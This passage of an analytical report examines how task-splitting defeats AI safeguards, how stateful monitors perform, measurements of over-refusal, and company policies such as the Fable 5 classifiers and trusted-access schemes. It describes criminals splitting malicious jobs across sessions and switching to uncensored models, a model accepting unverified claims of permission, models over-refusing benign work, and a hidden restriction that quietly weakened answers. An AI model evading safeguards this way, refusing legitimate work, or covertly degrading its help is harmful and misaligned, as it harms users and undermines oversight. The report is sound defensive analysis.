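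The researchers then used a small, cheap model to monitor the conversation. After each new step, it reassessed everything the user had asked so far. With a carefully written prompt, this sequential monitor stopped 93 per cent of attacks. It did better than OpenAI's o3-mini and Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for screening requests, while cutting costs by 90 per cent and delay by half.

The paper's abstract gives no false-block rate, which matters because a monitor that blocked every conversation would stop every attack. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured both how many harmful tasks monitors caught and how many benign ones they flagged. They took 582 harmful and 583 benign agent tasks from the same dataset, had Google's Gemma 4 play the agent and its tools, and let each monitor flag at most 10 per cent of the benign tasks. When Gemma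 4 also did the monitoring, a sequential monitor caught 95.6 per cent of the harmful tasks, and a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78.4 per cent.

A safeguard clearly does better when it can see the earlier requests. But a stateless safeguard could hardly have caught so many tasks if every step had been harmless by itself, so some of these tasks must be easier to recognise than the bank fraud. A 10 per cent limit on false positives is also generous, since few customers would put up with a service that stopped one legitimate job in ten.

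Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor first flagged a task. In one of their examples, the agent drafts a phishing email, sends it, collects the passwords that come back and mails the stolen data to the attacker. They counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it had finished the task. The sequential monitor's flags were well timed in only 16.6 per cent of harmful tasks, and the best monitor's in 49.5 per cent. Almost all the other flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves.

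Flagging the task early, during preparation, may be acceptable to a provider that cares only about stopping this attacker. But preparation is the part of the task that looks most like honest work, so a monitor that flags it could also wrongly block many harmless requests of kinds that the benchmark's benign tasks don't represent.

### Questions that only a guarded model can answer

To test a safeguard against splitting, researchers need tasks that strong models refuse when asked directly and that weak models can't do. If leading models answer a question directly, a wrongdoer has no reason to split it, and a monitor that lets the pieces through hasn't failed. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions in a leading misuse test. The tasks in other tests are too easy. Most of the models they tried scored above 80 per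 cent on the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, an older test, so a wrongdoer could do those tasks with a weak model and would gain nothing from using a strong one.

Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a 2025 test, keeps only questions that guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. Some cybersecurity questions passed both filters, but only 50 biology questions did, so each biology question is worth two percentage points of the biology score.

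Splitting the biology questions into smaller ones helped most against GPT-5, the model with the strictest refusals. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all the questions and got 1.3 per cent right. When a weak model asked it smaller questions and combined the answers, the score rose to 50.6 per cent. For o3-mini, which answered most of the questions directly, the score rose only from 77.7 to 81.2 per cent.

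The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's screening model, scored 0.60 when it judged requests one at a time, and 0.76 after training on examples of these attacks. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. This raised the trained model's score only to 0.79, but a larger model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, which means it still ranked the innocent user as more suspicious in 14 of every 100 pairs.

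The test simulated benign users, each with 10 to 400 earlier requests. Their requests came from biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models answer, so they are closer to matched benign requests than ordinary chat would be. Brown and colleagues plot the tradeoff between detection and errors without choosing a single false-block rate. They report that false positives rose significantly for every classifier when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history.

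### Agents that see one step at a time

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven models without any monitor. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful jobs in a simulated workplace, such as changing salaries or falsifying audit records. The models attempted each job as a single request and then as a series of steps, with no record at each step of the earlier ones.

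Six of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3 to 96.4 per cent of the whole jobs. When the jobs were split into steps, they refused at least one part in only 5.5 to 16.6 per cent of them. They fully completed at most 2.8 per cent of the whole jobs but 42.7 to 68.3 per cent of the split ones. The seventh model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused 23.8 per cent of the whole jobs and 1.8 per cent of the split ones.

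Agents still failed to complete many split jobs, and their mistakes caused 67.9 to 97.2 per cent of these failures, depending on the model. In one job, GPT-5 mini kept sending a database faulty commands until it ran out of steps, and in another it misread a colleague's reply and passed the wrong value to every later step. The first error came in the last third of the steps in 57 per cent of its failed runs, so it had often done most of the work. If later models make fewer mistakes, they will complete more of these jobs unless their safeguards also improve.

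Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7 per cent of the split jobs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 68.1 per cent. Opus 5 refused more of them, but only by about 8 percentage points, a third of the gap in completion. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the stronger models' failures mainly to overthinking. A developer that attributed all these failures to its safety training would overestimate that training's effect.

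DecompBench has no benign jobs for the agents, so it gives no false-block rate. Its results therefore don't show whether Opus 5 refused more steps because it recognised the harm or because it is more cautious with office work in general. Three screening models judged about 97 per cent of the individual steps benign, which suggests that a stateless safeguard strict enough to refuse these steps would also refuse a lot of ordinary work.

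### Refusals of legitimate requests

Researchers call a model's refusal of a legitimate request over-refusal. The first dedicated test, XSTest, used 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench later used 80,000. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several such tests in August 2026 on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol. The models refused only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of the XSTest prompts, but 15.2 to 45.2 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer set. A developer that reported only XSTest results could therefore make a model look as if it almost never over-refuses.

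Jordan also examined 265 requests that were not plainly harmful and that a model had refused on some tries and answered on others. All of them asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan asked for explanations of the same topics instead, the models answered every time for 263 of the 265. These refusals therefore mainly affect people like the choir, who need a working script and have little use for an explanation of mailing software.

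*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test using matched requests. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design tasks. The tasks in a set have the same framing, but one concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag, another a protein from a dangerous germ, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 refused most of the benign requests. It was much worse than earlier versions of Opus at distinguishing benign from dual-use requests, and it refused no more of the dual-use ones than they did.

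Weidener and colleagues measure that ability by subtracting the refusal rate for benign requests from the rate for dual-use requests. Grok 4.20 scored highest, with a difference of 0.787. However, the dual-use requests also have a legitimate research purpose, so a model can raise its score by refusing scientists who may be honest, and the model with the highest score does not necessarily have the best refusal policy.

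RefusalBench tests single requests, but false blocks matter more in work with many steps, because a refusal at any point can stop the whole job. If a model wrongly refused 2 per cent of steps, each independently of the others, the share of ten-step jobs it stopped would be

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

Tests of benign multi-step work give mixed results. In *SafeClawBench* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrongly refused at most 1 per cent of their runs on 42 benign tasks that involved tools. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) used 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, and three of its four models generally refused no more often in these long exchanges than in its shorter tests. But in *1GC-7RC* (2026), a set of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for untrusted code and refused to edit them. The researchers told every agent in advance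 that the files were its own, and Opus 4.7 still refused in one run.

Earlier turns in a model's context can lead it to refuse harmless tasks. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused none of its regular tasks at first, but refused 14.8 per cent after its context contained 20 examples of refusals. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent, but Qwen3-30B's reached only 0.8 per cent. A mistaken refusal early in a long job could therefore make some models more likely to refuse later steps.

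Earlier turns can also help an honest user. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulated 5,970 conversations in which a user with a benign purpose asks a question that sounds harmful and then explains. At first, 14 models supplied 10.5 to 37.6 per cent of the information the user needed, and after the explanations they supplied 37.0 to 75.2 per cent. A liar could give the same explanations, but the paper found that an outright refusal at the start gave no lasting safety advantage.

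Safeguards designed for long conversations often make models less helpful. *TRACE* (2026) compared several on Llama 3.1 8B, which fully answered 93.0 per cent of benign prompts without them. Red-Queen-Guard halved the average success rate of attacks, from 74.9 to 37.5 per cent, but it also reduced full answers to benign prompts to 78.8 per cent. The paper's own method kept full answers at about 93 per cent, so the loss isn't inevitable, at least on these prompts. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks until researchers added a safety check and an explicit option to refuse. They then refused over 90 per cent of harmful tasks, but also wrongly refused some benign ones.

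### When harmful requests are rare

Half the tasks in the test by Pramod and colleagues are harmful, whereas misuse of a real service is rare. Even if a monitor catches the same share of harmful tasks and wrongly flags the same share of benign ones in both settings, innocent users will make up a much larger share of the people it flags in real traffic. To keep the number of false blocks tolerable, the provider has to require stronger evidence before it acts, so the monitor misses more of the harmful tasks.

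*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss. Its monitor groups similar requests from different accounts and, when a group looks suspicious enough, has a language model read the requests together. The monitor can detect a task split across accounts only if the pieces are similar enough to be grouped together. GPT-5.2 agents carried out the pieces of 50 hacking tasks, GPT-4.1 mini served as the monitor, and the benign traffic came from records of coding agents and web chats.

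When benign conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, the monitor caught 81.1 to 87.2 per cent of the attacks and wrongly blocked 2.35 to 3.09 per cent of benign conversations. At a hundred to one, it caught 65.8 per cent of the attacks and wrongly blocked 1.47 per cent of benign conversations. That is about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations, compared with 272 harmful conversations in total. A different setting caught 85.0 per cent of the attacks but wrongly blocked 4.30 per cent of benign conversations.

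It still did better than a monitor that read each conversation separately, which caught 55 per cent of attacks at the lower false-block rate and had to block 9.01 per cent of benign conversations to catch 85 per cent of attacks. It also added almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests. But its advantage narrowed as benign traffic grew, and even a hundred-to-one ratio of benign to harmful traffic probably represents far more misuse than a popular service sees.

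A benchmark's benign examples may also differ from what people send in practice. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set each of its detectors to catch 90 per cent of the harmful conversations in its benchmark, then ran them on about 1,000 ordinary chats. The false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20 per cent, depending on the detector and the version of the benchmark used to set it. The researchers had already removed chats containing known unsafe keywords, so these figures exclude many of the innocent conversations that a monitor is most likely to misjudge.

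The results also depend on what counts as harm. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues needed realistic tasks, so they told their monitor to treat exercises from hacking competitions as forbidden. They say they aren't claiming that models should refuse such exercises. Students solve them legitimately to learn computer security, but under this policy, cutting off a student in the middle of an exercise would count as a correct detection.

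## How AI companies refuse precursor requests in practice

Researchers can choose a definition of harm for a single experiment, but a company that sells an AI model needs rules for millions of users, most of whom it knows nothing about. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such rules. Some companies also put separate safeguards around the model, and these can block many requests the model would have answered.

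### The written rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five core values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. But foreseeing the consequences of writing a mailing script requires knowing who wants it and why, and according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use".

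OpenAI has hard rules against the most serious harms, which users can't override. An earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits helping with terrorism or with the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new version keeps these principles. For most other requests, the model should assume that the user means well. If somebody asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, it should write one without first raising the ethics of tobacco.

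A new section on context explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a user intends. This is relevant to split tasks, because a model that follows the section could consider the requests for the bank-style template, the script and the list of retirement homes together. However, Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

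People who split a task to avoid a refusal also risk losing their accounts. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, anyone who circumvents the company's safeguards may lose access. OpenAI could therefore treat the splitting itself as a violation, even if it didn't object to any single answer, just as Congress outlawed splitting cash transactions to evade reporting rules.

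Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also trained its models to give "safe completions", which means judging the safety of the answer and not only the request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. That person may be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess the person's purpose. A model trained on safe completions can give as much help as is safe, perhaps by explaining the subject in general terms and leaving out the exact figures. OpenAI reports that this made its models safer and more helpful than training them to refuse, especially on dual-use requests.

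The method works better for a single dangerous question than for a task split into parts. The template, the script and the list are each safe, so a model that considered only the safety of each answer would supply all three. A partial answer also would not help the choir much, because it needs a working script.

Anthropic's constitution advises Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message. When a task is split across several requests, the result depends on how much of the conversation Claude includes. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask for a list of retirement homes is a fraudster, but the figure is one in 50 among people who have already asked for the template and the script. Claude would have little reason to hesitate if it imagined everyone who might send the last request, and much more if it imagined only those who might send all three, although 49 in 50 of them would still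 be honest.

The two companies also differ on what to do when the rules give no clear answer. OpenAI's 2025 version told models to default to inaction if two of the highest-ranking principles conflicted, whereas Anthropic tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is safe. OpenAI's instruction covered only conflicts between a few hard rules, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. Outsiders can check rules more easily, but a model with good judgement may handle unanticipated requests better.

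Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, mainly lists what users may not do, such as getting instructions for making illegal substances or manipulating a model into breaking the policy. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. These exceptions cover much dual-use work, but Google can apply them only if it has some idea of the user's purpose.

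All these documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that the document covers the model but not the monitoring and enforcement around it. The best-documented case of refusing precursor requests on a large scale involves such monitoring and enforcement.

### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The company had previously given models of this class only to selected organisations, because it considered their hacking abilities too dangerous for general use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic also launched a second version, Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

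Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for certain kinds of request and harmful output. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier detected such a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8 in this way.

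Anthropic also said that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback. Both statements can be true, because most people don't use the model for biology. If 30 in every 1,000 sessions concerned biology and all 30 fell back, 97 per cent of sessions would still be unaffected. The percentage therefore doesn't measure false blocks on matched benign requests.

Some of those people soon complained. CSO, a security publication, reported that routine work by Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, went to Opus 4.8 during his first tests. This included defensive tasks such as incident response and basic forensics. Other users had similar trouble. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

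Anthropic expected complaints when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The company sorts requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely benign, and clearly benign. It blocks the first two because of their content. It also blocks the third, which it calls the safety margin, because a classifier with no allowance for error would let some dangerous requests through. In June the margin was so wide that it included requests that were almost certainly innocent.

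Anthropic's main reason was uplift. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a weapon maker capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The company also argued that dangerous and beneficial biology are hard to tell apart. For example, scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Sophisticated wrongdoers can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research.

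Anthropic said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That is a fairly strong defence of the wide margin. Biologists would not have had Fable 5's help during the delay either, so they lost little from the early release beyond some frustration and interrupted work, while programmers and other users gained. Public benefit wasn't the only consideration, though. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. The defence also weakens with time, because a company that has already released its model has less reason to hurry with the classifier.

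Anthropic announced a new biology classifier on 7 August. Staff had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, describing benign uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. People could now usually get answers about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work.

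Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist might have noticed no improvement, even though the average user saw far fewer fallbacks. Anthropic would not count her blocked requests as mistakes, because it intends to block dual-use research regardless of who asks, but they are still false blocks if her work is legitimate.

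The announcement also omits a figure outsiders need to judge the change, which is how many harmful and dual-use requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic said only that it had verified the classifier would still generally catch them. A company can always reduce fallbacks by blocking less, so the 85 per cent reduction is an improvement only if the classifier became more accurate. That seems likely given the work that went into it, but the reduction alone doesn't prove it.

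Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. In its *System Card* (2026), a report on their abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It kept its existing biology safeguards. In cybersecurity, it began to let all users search source code for weaknesses, which both defenders and intruders do. But because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic widened the safety margin for the cybersecurity requests it still blocked.

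Anthropic reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, although the classifiers were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5. It defined a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. A benign request in the safety margin may not count under that definition, since Anthropic blocks the margin on purpose. The August announcement had described such requests as false positives, so the two claims may not be directly comparable.

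### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 had another restriction at launch that users couldn't see. When the model detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it still answered but gave less effective help. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

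The policy drew immediate criticism. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while holding others back. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised, said it had made the wrong tradeoff and promised to make the restriction visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

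Hiding a safeguard can hinder wrongdoers. A visible refusal gives them information, as a database auditor's refusal can, and someone who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately weak may waste weeks on it. Publishing the policy removed only part of this advantage, since readers of the system card still couldn't tell which answers it affected.

A hidden restriction harms honest users more than an open refusal does. Someone who is openly refused can rephrase the question, complain or go to another company, but someone who gets a deliberately weak answer may build on it without knowing that it's weak. Users also can't report false blocks that they can't see, so the company loses its best source of information about its own errors. Once people know that some of the model's weak answers are deliberate, they have some reason to suspect that its ordinary mistakes are too. In this case, a restriction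 that affected only 0.03 per cent of traffic damaged trust among researchers who would usually have supported the company's safety measures.

Disclosing even an ordinary fallback to another model matters because scientists need to know which model produced a result in order to repeat it. The technology vendor IntuitionLabs advises research teams using Fable 5.1 to record every fallback and repeat any important analysis. They can do this only because the AI company discloses the switch. A company can disclose that it blocked a request without revealing exactly what triggered the block, which keeps most of the benefit of secrecy without misleading anyone.

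### Trusted access

Companies can reduce false blocks by giving verified people help they withhold from everyone else. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets life-science professionals use several Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs describes it as invitation-only and for vetted researchers. In September Anthropic was also preparing a Cyber Verification Program, which would relax the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for approved people and organisations.

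OpenAI has similar schemes, including Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company began offering approved defenders two tiers of access on 7 August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for finding security weaknesses and checking their fixes. Blue is for most defensive work and includes general-purpose models. The work must be part of an explicitly authorised engagement, so approval depends on the job as well as the person.

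OpenAI's biology scheme has more steps. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, OpenAI began offering a model called GPT-6 Rosalind Research to a limited set of customers on 30 October. OpenAI must approve both the organisation and the individual user, and approval for a related product, Rosalind Discovery, doesn't count. The model is off by default for companies on the enterprise plan, so an administrator also has to turn it on.

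Requiring two approvals makes some sense, because an employer can confirm that a person works on vaccines and discipline her if she misuses the model. The requirement resembles the EU's licensing of chemical buyers, except that a company makes the decision.

The people left out mostly have nobody to vouch for them. They include students, scientists between jobs, small laboratories without a compliance office, and amateurs who look for security flaws. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a product and plans to report it may still lack authorisation from the product's owner. Invitation-only programmes are even harder for outsiders to join, because good candidates unknown to the company can't apply. These people may be few, but they face most of the remaining false blocks, since everyday users have regained access and large institutions can qualify for approval.

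Approval also doesn't prevent all misuse. A verified researcher can turn dishonest, or someone else can take over her account, and either person could then use the model without its strongest protections. That is a reason to keep monitoring approved users, but hardly a reason to refuse them all, since the company knows who they are and can end their access.

### Thirty days of records

A safeguard can connect requests made on different days only if the company keeps them. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through another company's service. It said this would help it detect complex attacks, including those spread across many requests, and identify false positives. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after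 30 days in almost all cases.

The rule applies to everyone, though it is meant to catch very few people. A law firm or hospital may have a duty to keep its clients' information private, and it now has to trust Anthropic's promises as well as its own precautions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns business customers that safety monitoring is now closely connected to what the government may be able to see. Stored conversations can also become public through the courts. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, for example, the judge refused to seal all the records.

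Keeping records for thirty days is a compromise, because a longer period would let a monitor consider more of a user's history but would also expose more private material if somebody stole the records. Each company's records also cover only its own customers, as each bank's did in Ratzlaf's case. Retaining records is necessary for the kind of monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will work.

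The industry has not settled on this approach. TechSpot reported that Anthropic's September release came with an arrangement that gives customers more control over data and logging while its safety controls remain active. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks edits to company documents, lists an OpenAI article of 19 August entitled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models". Zero data retention normally means that a provider doesn't store a customer's requests after answering them. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it will find it much harder to recognise a task spread over several weeks. Customers with sensitive work may reasonably prefer zero retention, which gives companies that want their business a reason to offer it.

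### What companies and investigators have seen

The strongest public evidence of people misusing models by splitting up harmful tasks comes from computer crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports on research that Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published on 4 August 2026. Talos recovered logs from criminals' own computers that showed their requests to AI coding assistants from several companies. The criminals had divided their projects into parts small enough that no single request looked harmful. Talos concluded that the assistants' safeguards "did not provide much protection" and found no sophisticated attempts to evade them.

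Unverified claims of permission were also effective. The model at first described one operator's bulk-mail campaign as close to phishing, but changed its assessment after he made a single claim about who the recipients were. His file names contradicted the claim, and the model added an excuse he hadn't offered. This is a real version of the choir's request for a mailing script, but here the model already had evidence that something was wrong. Anthropic's September system card suggests that the weakness persists, since Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

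In another case, a beginner used a model to build tools for flooding websites with traffic and ended up controlling nearly 2,000 televisions. The model started refusing only after it had supplied the basic functions. He then struggled to get more help from it, so the late refusal had some effect, but much less than an early one would have had.

Talos found that the results depended largely on what the criminals could already do. Beginners made working programs but couldn't improve them, while skilled operators built platforms the investigators called "astonishing". This supports Linder and colleagues' concern about capable attackers, although the logs can't show how much the skilled operators would have achieved without AI.

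When a model refused, some users switched to another. One operator left a restricted model in the middle of an operation and moved to an uncensored one, which finished the work. The refusal delayed him by little more than the time it took to switch. Switching may not work for the most difficult biology, where Anthropic believes its model can do things no other source can.

The Talos logs probably make refusals look less effective than they are. They came from people who were already committing crimes with these tools, so anyone who gave up after a refusal is much less likely to appear in them. The logs are good evidence that splitting tasks works for some criminals, but not of how many give up after a refusal.

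Much less is public about biology and poisons. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons and poisons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Scientists and defence experts later examined how accurate and helpful the model had been. Pearl thought reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models, though the technology was advancing.

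Hundreds of people is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. For example, 500 people among 500 million users would be one in a million, the same proportion that Anthropic uses to illustrate when a task may be too dangerous to help with. The true number could be higher, because the count misses anyone who went unnoticed, and people who asked for the same information in harmless pieces would have been harder to notice. The count could also overstate the danger, since many of them may have been curious, writing a thriller or testing the model.

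## Applying the legal and religious tests to requests made to an AI model

Jurists developed the legal and religious tests for people such as potters, grocers and would-be kidnappers, whose conduct others could observe, but an AI model usually receives only text. The following four requests show where the tests still agree and where they conflict.

An unknown user asks an advanced question about a dangerous virus. Nearly everyone who asks it does legitimate research, but the answer could help somebody make a weapon, and no other source explains the point as well. Another user, who already has the bank-style template and the mailing script, asks in the same conversation for a list of retirement homes. A user with a new account asks only for the list. A man writes that he is going to beat up his brother-in-law tonight, then asks when the last bus leaves for his brother-in-law's town.

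| Test | Virology question | List, after template and script | List alone, new account | Bus times, after the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shatibi's grades | Harm is rare: answer | Harm is probably still rare: answer | Harm is rare: answer | Harm is probable: refuse |
| River test | Refuse a known wrongdoer, who has no other source | List is public: no biblical ban | List is public: no biblical ban | Timetable is public: no biblical ban |
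| Stated-purpose rule | Answer | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Catholic cooperation | Remote help: answer for a grave enough reason | Remote help: an ordinary reason is enough | Answer | Refuse without a grave reason |
| Substantial step | User has attempted nothing | User has attempted nothing | User has attempted nothing | Probably no attempt yet |
| Supplier cases | No knowledge of a crime: may answer | Suspicion only: may answer | May answer | Possible liability, especially in England |

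None of the tests forbids sending the list to the new account. None clearly forbids it after the template and the script either, because even if one in 50 people who ask for all three is a fraudster, fraud is still unlikely. The potter's limit on oil jars comes closest to a reason for refusing, but it works because an honest household has no use for forty jars, whereas a credit union that is moving a branch might well want to write to the retirement homes nearby.

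The model could therefore supply the list and see what the user asks for next. If he then asks for finished notices in the name of a bank he doesn't work for, there are few honest explanations for the request. He might write the notices himself instead, but a user who can do that could also have found the list without the model.

The threat is much better evidence than the sequence of requests. A model can reasonably believe a stated bad purpose more readily than a stated good one, because wrongdoers have strong reason to invent good purposes and people have little to gain by inventing bad ones. A threat may still be a joke or a line from a play. The rabbis faced this problem with the man who said he wanted wheat for idol worship, and they told the seller to take him at his word. But the stated-purpose rule covers only help with that purpose, so a model can still give a pancake recipe to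 someone who has made a threat.

### Rare but catastrophic harm

Applying al-Shatibi's grades to the virology question gives an uncomfortable result, since they permit any useful act that rarely leads to harm, however bad the harm is. *Al-Dharā'iʿ dalam Ijtihad Menurut al-Qarāfiyy dan al-Shāṭibiyy* (Abdul Majid, 2023), a Malay study of al-Shatibi and al-Qarafi, gives a version of the doctrine that, like al-Burhani's, takes into account how serious the harm is as well as how often it occurs. Harm to life counts for more than harm to property, and harm to many people counts for more than harm to a few. Under this version, a jurist could block the virology question and allow the list of retirement homes, even if the same tiny share of people misused each.

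It is less clear how small a chance of disaster is enough to justify refusing a request. Abdul Majid gives the example of a farmer who sprays poison on vegetables to kill insects. The farmer's purpose is lawful, but he may not spray if he expects the poison to kill somebody. Few people would say they expect something with a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so the example doesn't settle the virology question.

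Al-Zarkashi, a 14th-century jurist, went further. Shamsuddin reports that he would block, as a precaution, even something certain not to lead to wrong if it is mixed with things that do. The honest virologist's request fits this rule well, because her own use of the answer is harmless but the model can't distinguish her request from a weapon maker's. Anthropic's reason for a safety margin is similar. But practically every harmless request is mixed with a few harmful ones, so a provider that applied the rule consistently would have to withhold the list and the timetable too. The rule is usable only if the provider limits it to very grave harms.

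Criminal law offers little help here. Under Holmes's test, the gravity of a crime counts, but the defendant must also be dangerously close to committing it, and a question about a virus may be years of work away from an outbreak. The court in *Lauria* suggested treating grave crimes more strictly, but only when the supplier knows about one. These rules are for deciding whether a particular person is guilty, and no court should convict a virologist because a stranger might build a weapon. A provider that restricts a topic for everyone is not judging her guilt, so it can consider gravity much earlier than a court can.

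### Help the user could get elsewhere

The river test depends on what the wrongdoer could have done alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, applies the same idea to the misuse of AI. How much a model adds depends partly on the user's expertise. In the rabbis' terms, a beginner may be on the far side of the river while a trained scientist can already reach the cup, so the same reply could break the rule for one and not the other. A model that doesn't know who is asking can only estimate how many of the likely wrongdoers need its help.

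It makes no difference who owns the item, though. Ohr Somayach's *Avoda Zara 2-8* explains that handing a nazirite a cup of wine across the river is wrong even if the wine is his. By the same reasoning, a model that improves a false bank notice the fraudster drafted has helped him as much as one that writes it from scratch, provided he could not have improved it without help.

The river test and the stated-purpose rule conflict in the case of the bus timetable. Anyone can look up a bus, so under the river test giving the time breaks no biblical law. But the Mishnah forbids changing coins for a man who says he needs them to pay workers in the seventh year, even though he could presumably get change from somebody else. Medieval jurists could explain the difference through the lesser, rabbinic ban. The Ritva's version of that ban covers the bus request because the man has stated his intention,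 but the Ketav Sofer's doesn't because the help comes before the assault.

The stated-purpose rule gives the better answer here. An unknown user is probably honest, so the fact that he could find the information elsewhere is a good reason to help him. But once a man has said he plans to assault someone, no honest user loses anything if the model refuses him. He may find the timetable elsewhere in a minute, but the model can decline to take part and use its reply to urge him to stay at home.

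### Whether anyone is an accomplice

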